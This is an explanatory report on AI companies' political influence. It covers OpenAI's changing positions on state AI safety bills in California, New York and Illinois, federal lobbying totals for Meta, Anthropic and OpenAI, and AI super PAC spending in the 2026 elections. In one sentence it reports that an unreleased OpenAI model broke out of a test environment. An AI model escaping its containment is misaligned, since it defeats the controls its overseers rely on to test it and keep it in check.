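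Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 without that exemption. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state. The law keeps CalCompute as a plan and protects whistleblowers, but it does not require outside audits.

During the debate, OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's Nathan Calvin, who was campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, a co-founder who objected to its conversion into a for-profit company. Calvin alleges that OpenAI used that case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. According to Goldman, he says the company implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode. He has also said the subpoena demanded his private communications about the bill.

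Kwon responded on X in October 2025 that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding Encode because the group had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. He said that subpoenas are a routine part of litigation and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, but had only suggested ways to align it with other standards. His colleague Joshua Achiam wrote publicly that the company's conduct did not seem great.

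Encode's brief gives OpenAI a plausible reason to ask about Musk's money, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also demanded messages about a California safety bill. The bill had little to do with whether OpenAI could change its corporate form. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it meant to frighten anyone. But a small advocacy group had to deal with a large company's lawyers in the last weeks of a legislative fight, and other groups would have noticed.

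### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December. She first proposed replacing its entire text with wording almost verbatim from SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. They also agreed to delay the law's start to January 2027, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

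The law lost its audits along the way. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that the requirement disappeared after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. (The Springfield Business Journal says New York still requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify.)

Calvin blames OpenAI for pressing Hochul to copy California. Lehane largely agrees but calls it a success. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he said he and other OpenAI lobbyists had done particularly well in California and New York by working through the governors, whom he called "incredibly important". He wanted states to "mirror each other" and create a national standard in practice. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. Hochul's office did not respond.

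OpenAI was not alone. The American Prospect also names the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the trade group Tech:NYC, and a group aligned with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, so some of the weakening was probably her own choice. IAPP reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the version she signed. By then Leading the Future, the network Brockman helps fund, was opposing the bill's lead sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress.

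### Illinois

The clearest contradiction came in Illinois in the same month as the blueprint, when OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophes. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) explains that the protection covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. It applied even if the model had helped somebody make a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a company had to publish a safety plan and must not have caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly".

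Suppose Alder, the invented frontier developer, carelessly releases a model that helps a terrorist group poison a city's water, and 300 people die. Under SB 3444, the families would have to show that Alder meant to cause the disaster or knowingly ignored the danger, not just that it was careless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind is usually legally irrelevant when it engages in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

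OpenAI said it supported the bill because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card," and backed SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

OpenAI then reversed itself in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it moved Illinois towards a common national standard, and had been "silent" on the shield. That explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the most valuable thing in the bill for a developer, and the bill's sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's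 *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Lehane later told WIRED that the blanket support had been an oversight.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the successor to the bill Anthropic had supported. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors to check their compliance. This was apparently the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill, according to Transformer. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, the Washington Examiner reported.

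Even Calvin was pleasantly surprised, telling Politico that he would have expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California and New York laws "without audits". He thought OpenAI's approach in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" after a record he called "extremely reactive and haphazard".

### Did OpenAI object to the aims, or only to the method?

Salvaggio also offers a more charitable explanation of OpenAI's position on SB 1047. The company may have thought that states shouldn't regulate frontier models, or it may have objected to the bill's details rather than its goals. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Altman asked for a federal agency in 2023, Kwon brings up federal leadership on every page of his letter, and most of the blueprint is addressed to the federal government.

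But OpenAI was not consistent about what belonged to the states. In 2024 Kwon told Wiener to leave chemical, biological and nuclear risks to the federal government. In 2026 the company supported a state bill that would have set liability for harm from those risks. It is odd to say that a state may not require a developer to guard against a bioweapon but may excuse the developer afterwards. A dislike of state rules also can't explain why Altman sounded so different to the Senate in 2025, since both of his hearings were about federal law.

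OpenAI had a practical reason to change its approach. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, and Lehane wrote to Newsom six weeks later. He told Politico that the question in states such as California was no longer whether to regulate but "what kind" of regulation to choose. A company can sincerely prefer a federal law and still work with the states when Congress fails to pass one, but OpenAI could have done that in 2024, when Congress had not passed one either.

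The second part of the kinder reading, about details, holds up better. SB 1047 and SB 315 both require annual outside audits and leave enforcement to a state attorney general, yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and endorsed SB 315. The bills differ in the legal exposure they create for developers. SB 1047 set a legal standard of reasonable care and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 315, the Illinois bill, auditors check whether a company has followed its own published framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). For the $1 billion model, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a hundred times as much under SB 1047.

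OpenAI probably objected to the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a release or cost it serious money, even though its letter was about federalism. That is self-interested, but it isn't the same as opposing all oversight, and OpenAI has since asked for more. In July 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) added whistleblower protections to the federal requirements the company supports. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company asked California for stricter rules in August, after one of its unreleased models had broken out of a test environment.

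The audits in Illinois do not begin until January 2028. If Congress preempts the state's law before then, OpenAI will have supported an audit requirement without being audited under it.

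## How much did OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic spend on lobbying?

OpenAI spent $1.2 million lobbying the federal government in the quarter when it published the April blueprint, its highest quarterly total up to then. Anthropic spent $1.97 million that quarter, also a record for the company. Meta spent $5.99 million, less than in the previous quarter but about three times as much as Anthropic.

### Spending by quarter

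These are the sums the companies reported for federal lobbying, in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 8.0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Q2 2025 | 5.8 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Q4 2025 | 6.5 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Q1 2026 | 7.1 | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.99 | 1.97 | 1.20 |
| Q3 2026 | 5.9 | see below | see below |

The 2025 amounts come from four news reports on the filings, from Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025) to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The amounts for the first quarter of 2026 come from Munis's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026), and those for the second quarter come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta's latest figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying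 as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Two of the companies' own forms match these reports. Anthropic (2026) declared $1,560,000 for the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 for the last quarter of 2025.

For the second quarter of 2025, Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) put Anthropic's spending at $910,000, but three months later Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) put it at $920,000. OpenAI's $620,000 for that quarter excludes another $150,000 that its nonprofit arm reported separately.

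*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. That total doesn't fit the rows above it. A 23% rise implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have added the separate reports of the outside firms these companies hire, which would count some of the money twice. Its figures are good evidence that spending rose again, but Nvidia could account for much of the increase.

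### Anthropic and OpenAI grew fastest, Meta spent most

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's spending rose by 88% to $2.22 million. Meta's fell by about 5% to $13.1 million, still more than twice what the other two spent together.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending grew so fast partly because both companies started from almost nothing. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024. Meta was spending 22 times as much as Anthropic in early 2025 and three times as much by the spring of 2026.

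Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg.

### How a company reports its lobbying

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists files a form with Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The company reports its total lobbying spending as a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists its lobbyists, the issues they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not have to say which officials they met, what they asked for, or how much it spent on each issue.

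The law counts contacts with lawmakers, their staff and senior executive-branch officials about legislation, rules, policy or contracts, along with the research and planning done for those contacts. An employee normally qualifies as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. Sam Altman can therefore meet senators without appearing on the form. He was not among the four in-house lobbyists OpenAI named for the last quarter of 2025. In June 2026, the company confirmed that he would meet administration officials and lawmakers of both parties to discuss AI, according to the Revolving Door Project.

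Lobbying contacts do not include testimony to a committee, comments on a proposed rule, material distributed to the public, or written answers to an official's request for specific information. The public therefore could not use lobbying disclosures to track the kind of information-gathering Jeff Hauser recommends.

OpenAI's April blueprint falls under the exception for public material. If its staff prepared parts of it for use in private meetings, the cost of that work would count toward the quarterly total but would not be listed separately. The total also excludes OpenAI's spending on research grants, model credits, public events and its press campaign, unless that spending supports a lobbying contact. Donations to election campaigns are excluded too, and the law covers them through separate reports.

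State lobbying is a larger omission for these companies. Chris Lehane credits OpenAI's success in California and New York to its work with the governors, and none of that work has to appear in the federal total. OpenAI and Anthropic were also backing rival bills in Illinois that spring. Meta says it regularly discloses both its state and federal lobbying, but state reports are hard to add up because each state has its own rules.

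Some federal totals include state lobbying. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, notes that some filers add it by mistake. Others may include it legally, because the law lets companies use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which covers state lobbying and appeals to the public. Anthropic used the lobbying law's narrower definition for its first-quarter figure. Comparisons between companies are therefore less precise than figures rounded to the nearest $10,000 suggest.

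Companies can also pay for advice that nobody has to disclose. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that hired the lobbying firm Forbes Tate to help with its messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so those fees are not public. Bloomberg Government says the total spent on influencing AI policy is impossible to quantify.

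### Why Meta's total is not an AI budget

Meta's highest quarterly spending in the table was $8 million, in the first quarter of 2025. It was then facing a federal antitrust case over its ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Axios, Meta's lobbyists worked that quarter on AI as well as content policy, political ads, misinformation, encryption, privacy, taxes on digital services, trade, children's safety, immigration and Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what users post.

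Meta does not have to divide its lobbying total among these subjects, so any estimate of its spending on AI lobbying is a guess. If a tenth of its lobbying budget for the second quarter of 2026 went to AI, it spent about $600,000, half of OpenAI's total. If a third did, it spent about $2 million, roughly as much as Anthropic.

Even Meta might struggle to separate its spending on AI lobbying from the rest. A bill on children's safety could cover both Instagram and an AI chatbot, and one meeting with a senator's staff could deal with both. Electricity for data centres is only partly an AI issue, since Meta uses them for social media as well as for training models.

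OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals are a much better measure of spending on AI lobbying than Meta's, because AI is nearly all they sell, but they cover more than AI regulation. Part of Anthropic's money went on its dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. Much of the lobbying OpenAI listed concerned copyright and computing infrastructure, and a company can win on both without changing any rule about model safety.

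### The issues they listed

Anthropic's forms are unusually detailed. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists twelve specific bills, on subjects such as chip exports, military AI, children's safety and the effect of AI on jobs. It also lists AI legislation, regulations and standards in general, along with distillation, health care and energy. Anthropic contacted only Congress and the White House in the first quarter, but in the second it also contacted the Commerce and Treasury departments.

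OpenAI disclosed far less in its form for the last quarter of 2025. It listed AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy but didn't name any bills, although the law calls for bill numbers as far as practicable. The form shows that OpenAI talked to Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments about AI, but not whether it discussed audits. OpenAI's topics were much the same in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

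Meta's AI lobbying has covered regulation, chip exports, copyright and training workers to use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the company also lobbied on AI transparency and energy infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Even a detailed form doesn't show which side a company is on. Anthropic named the KIDS Act, a package of child-safety measures, but said only that it had lobbied on the provisions about AI and online safety. It could have supported the bill, opposed it or asked for a small amendment.

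Gold reported that antitrust became a topic for the AI labs in the third quarter. It was one of the subjects missing from OpenAI's blueprint. A lab might want the government to restrain a larger rival, or it might want legal protection for cooperating with one. Such protection would matter for the "pause" that the heads of frontier companies called for in September, because competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

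### How many lobbyists

Meta paid for 86 lobbyists in each of the first two quarters of 2026, or about one for every six members of Congress. These counts come from the political reform group Issue One's *New report details how Big Tech injects huge sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The number of lobbyists stayed the same even though Meta's spending fell by 15% between those quarters.

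Anthropic named seven in-house lobbyists in both quarters, and OpenAI named four at the end of 2025. These numbers are not comparable with Issue One's count of 86 for Meta, which includes lobbyists at outside firms. OpenAI has used the outside firms Akin Gump and Miller Strategies, and Anthropic hired at least two around the start of 2026. The research group OpenSecrets found that OpenAI went from three lobbyists in 2023 to 18 in 2024, and that Meta added 21 in 2025.

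One lobbyist can also work for several rivals. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, and 31 of them worked at firms that represented at least two of the six. Such firms may have to keep their clients' work separate when the clients disagree, but they also make it easier for companies to cooperate when they want the same thing.

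Three of Anthropic's seven lobbyists were new in the first quarter of 2026, when its lobbying spending nearly doubled, and all three had worked in government. One had been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate, and another had left a House member's office that January. The hires show how quickly a company can recruit people who know Congress well. They aren't necessarily improper, since the waiting period for a House member's former aides applies only to contacts with that member's office.

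The AI companies account for a small part of lobbying on AI. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites a Public Citizen analysis that found more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Most of those lobbyists' clients don't build frontier models, because hospitals, banks and record companies also have an interest in AI rules.

### Why spending rose

Lehane explained OpenAI's spending in a text message to Bloomberg Government, comparing AI to the printing press and electricity and saying that "everyone should care about AI policy". That is a reason to lobby on AI, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI spent nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

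Events explain more of the spending. Anthropic's jump in early 2026 came during its dispute with the Pentagon, and the issues it reported lobbying on included military procurement, supply-chain risk and its acceptable-use policy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which forced it to take models offline while it negotiated. The government also delayed OpenAI's latest model that quarter. Both companies were preparing to go public, according to The Next Web. Congress was busier too. POGO cites an American Action Forum count of at least 99 AI-related bills by October, about half of them meant to reduce harms.

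Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, described Anthropic and OpenAI as "two companies with different exposure buying down different risks". In *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*, he said Anthropic's money went mainly to export controls and safety standards, and OpenAI's to copyright, energy and infrastructure. These subjects broadly match those on the companies' lobbying forms, but the forms don't divide spending by issue, so Hoefer was inferring where the money went.

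Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*.

### What the totals reveal about influence

Michael Beckel of Issue One told Munis that lobbying is one way companies try to "buy access and influence". The filings are good evidence that companies try to get access. A company with 86 lobbyists can follow many bills at once and speak to far more offices than a small campaign group can. But the totals are a poor guide to whether officials then did what the company wanted.

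Nvidia spent $620,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, the same as OpenAI's main company and about a ninth of what Meta spent. Axios nevertheless described Nvidia that July as "securing major wins in Washington". A year later, by contrast, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic during its highest-spending quarter yet for lobbying. High spending can be a sign that a company is losing, because a company in trouble has more reason to lobby.

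Some AI companies favour more oversight, and other industries spend money to restrain AI companies, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, spent more than $1 million on lobbyists in 2025, largely to protect copyright. Its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, said the Trump administration's views had moved towards the association's between May and December. He is a lobbyist describing his own success, but OpenAI was also lobbying on copyright in those months.

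The most specific claim about influence in Issue One's analysis is that Meta tried to insert a provision into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given its industry immunity from lawsuits over child safety and privacy. The claim doesn't depend on a spending total. Meta would only have to name the bill on a disclosure form, so proving the claim would take a draft of the text or a witness to the negotiations.

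## What did the AI industry's election money achieve?

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, but it is hard to name a seat that their money clearly decided. The competitive general election they spent the most on was in South Carolina, and their side lost. A candidate whom no AI company had spent heavily to elect won their most expensive primary, in Manhattan. The money may still have changed what legislators are willing to propose, which can't be determined from election results.

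### The three main funders

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a $100 million project. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. The group copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. Its arm Think Big spends on Democratic races, and another arm, American Mission, spends on Republican ones. A third arm, Building the Future, started running ads for supporters of data centres in mid-October 2026. Nathan Leamer runs its affiliate Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on issues and doesn't have to name its donors.

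Public First formed a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its parent is the nonprofit Public First Action. Public First also has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and Defending Our Values PAC, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to WYSU (2026).

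Meta focused mostly on state politics. It funded Forge the Future, which supports Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats in Illinois. It also put $45 million into another committee and $20 million into one for California, but *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists both as dormant. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta and Google jointly back another super PAC.

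The sums for the first two networks below come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of the Citation Needed tracker that the writer Molly White builds from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's super PACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the nonprofit; Anthropic staff, $3.2 million to the super PACs | Meta |
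| Raised | $80.8 million by the super PACs | $12.9 million by the super PACs (incomplete) | At least $65 million |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races | $1.9 million by June |
| Policy aim | One federal framework that overrides stricter state rules | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones | State lawmakers friendly to the industry |
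| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million | Texas |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million | Illinois |
| Opposing candidates | $8.2 million, all against one Democrat | $0.8 million, all against Republicans | None known |

Public First's super PACs must have raised more than $12.9 million, because they spent nearly twice that. Much of the rest probably came from the nonprofit, Public First Action. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit sent the Democratic arm nearly $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Public First Action told Axios that it had raised $80 million by the end of June, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. Anthropic therefore accounts for about a quarter of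 the nonprofit's money, and the public doesn't know where most of the rest came from.

Leading the Future has a similar gap. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), about $60 million more than its super PACs ever disclosed. Some of the difference could be pledges or Build American AI's income. The network's spending is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, it sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

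Public First looks like a Democratic network because it spent $13.2 million on Alex Bores. Excluding his Manhattan race, it spent $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats. Both networks leaned Republican elsewhere, although they wanted different things from Congress.

### Company gifts, personal gifts and OpenAI

Meta and Anthropic gave as companies. Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its gift on elections, according to the Intercept investigation *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But if Anthropic pays for a group's policy campaigns, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs, and five Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million more.

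OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It added that staff who give money, including its president, Greg Brockman, speak only for themselves. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) nevertheless names OpenAI and Sam Altman among donors who together gave more than $180 million to industry super PACs and nonprofits. The filings support OpenAI's account at least for Leading the Future, since the donor list in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows gifts from the Brockmans but none from the company. The list also classes Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts as personal, although reporters often attribute that $50 million to their investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

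Altman's own political donations were mostly small. His largest in 2025 to a party or candidate was $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. He had also given $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration.

The Brockmans gave almost a third of the money that Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed raising. On 1 June, OpenAI's global affairs team said that the company "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations", according to the Revolving Door Project. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, who runs that team, helped advise on creating the super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy believe that he also picked Josh Vlasto, a Democratic operative, to co-lead the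 network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. A statement from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, calls the network Lehane's "brainchild", though Lehane's answer was "That's not OpenAI."

OpenAI's statement could be literally true, since executives can help design and fund a group that their company does not direct. But it is incomplete because it omits Lehane's role.

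Ten days later Brockman told staff that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. Leading the Future had promised that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, but Brockman wrote in a message obtained by the New York Times that they had no plans to (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In July, some of his colleagues pledged a total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's change of mind.

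### The contest over Alex Bores

Bores was a New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier models. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future chose him as its first target.

Its ads did not mainly argue against the RAISE Act. One attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and linked him to immigration raids because Palantir sells software to the immigration agency. Bores left Palantir in 2019 and says he quit over that work. In January he sent the super PAC a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the ad was false, but the group did not back down, according to City & State (2026). Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, backs Leading the Future.

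By mid-February the network had spent $1.1 million against Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then entered the race with $450,000 in his favour, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported. A week before the vote, Bores put the spending against him at $10 million in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, and wrote that the result would show every other politician "whether AI can be checked at all".

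The final sums depend on which committees one counts. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores and Public First's Democratic arm spent $13.2 million for him, a total close to Sledge's figure of $21.3 million for the two networks. Other groups that favour AI regulation also supported Bores. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) puts total super PAC support for him at nearly $19 million. Bores therefore had more than twice as much AI money on his side as against him.

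Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Lasher won with 39% of the vote and Bores came second, according to Fortune (2026). That night Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future wanted to keep Bores out of Congress, and he did not get in, but it is much less clear that its ads were the reason. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, had put $10 million behind Lasher, so the race involved three large sums of money. The attacks may have cost Bores votes, but they also brought him national attention and probably some of the $19 million. A single election result is not enough to separate these effects.

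The industry also gained little on policy, since Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. Bores told The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. He may have had reason to say so as the losing candidate, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also says that the money made AI more visible to voters.

For Public First, the race was a plain loss. It put 57% of its election money into one candidate who didn't win.

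### The November results

Both networks were less active in the general election. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by 29 October, when Sledge published his analysis, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had $34 million on hand and had spent $7.4 million, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two organisers who had campaigned against the industry, says Leading the Future pulled back because it feared its support would hurt its candidates.

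It made an exception in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." The day after the election, White counted nearly $4.1 million of AI money for Graham. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $4.8 million, and White's tracker now lists $5.2 million.

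White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) lists the competitive races that analysts had called by the morning of 4 November. These are the ones with AI money in them, with the crypto money removed:

| Race | AI money | Who spent it | Did their side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Graham (R) | Leading the Future | No |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
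| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Public First | No |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Leading the Future | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | $612,000 against Buckhout | Guardrails Alliance | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
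| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Yes |
| Colorado 8th district | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | You Can Push Back | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Public First | Yes |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back, a super PAC that mainly advocates AI regulation.

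About $7.6 million of this money supported losers and $2.5 million supported winners. The groups that want more regulation did better than Leading the Future, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First also did poorly with Republicans. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most of the Republicans either camp supported in the closest races lost.

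The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. In such a year, a donor who supports Republicans in close races will lose most of them, whatever the donor's industry. AI was also unpopular in its own right, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. But those results don't show how many votes Graham lost because of AI, let alone how many Collins lost, who received less than $1 million in AI support.

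### White's analysis and the crypto share

Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the elections. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White argues that most of the money that could have made a difference backed losers. She sorts the races by independent forecasters' ratings and counts those rated Toss-up or Lean as competitive. In races rated Likely or Solid, she classes money for the favourite as backing a likely or safe winner, and money for the other candidate as backing an underdog. The *Election results* page of her tracker scores primary money separately, by whether the group got the result it wanted.

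On 4 November, White had results for twelve competitive races, and the side the super PACs supported had lost nine of them. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

Crypto super PACs spent $170 million of the $250 million, leaving roughly $80 million for AI. The crypto PACs put more than $64 million into the Ohio Senate race alone, where Sherrod Brown won despite their opposition. Ohio accounts for about six-sevenths of the losing money, and White mentions no AI money in that race. The AI sums in the table above total only about $10 million. Roughly three-quarters of that went to losing candidates, which is close to the rate for crypto and AI together, but with so few races a single result changes the rate a great deal. If Graham had won, most of the AI money would have been on the winning side.

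The two industries are also hard to separate completely. Duong (2026) points out in *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders fund both Fairshake and Leading the Future, and that the two networks have spent in some of the same races. A legislator who wants to please those donors may not care which of their super PACs the money comes from.

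White's method has another limitation for AI because the networks spent most of their money in primaries. The primary in a safe seat often decides who goes to Congress, and it may have been competitive even if the seat looks safe in November. Across crypto and AI, 72% of the primary money for seats on the November ballot had gone to the winning side, so the super PACs look much more successful in primaries.

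### What the super PACs claimed, and why win rates mislead

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had supported winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported losers.

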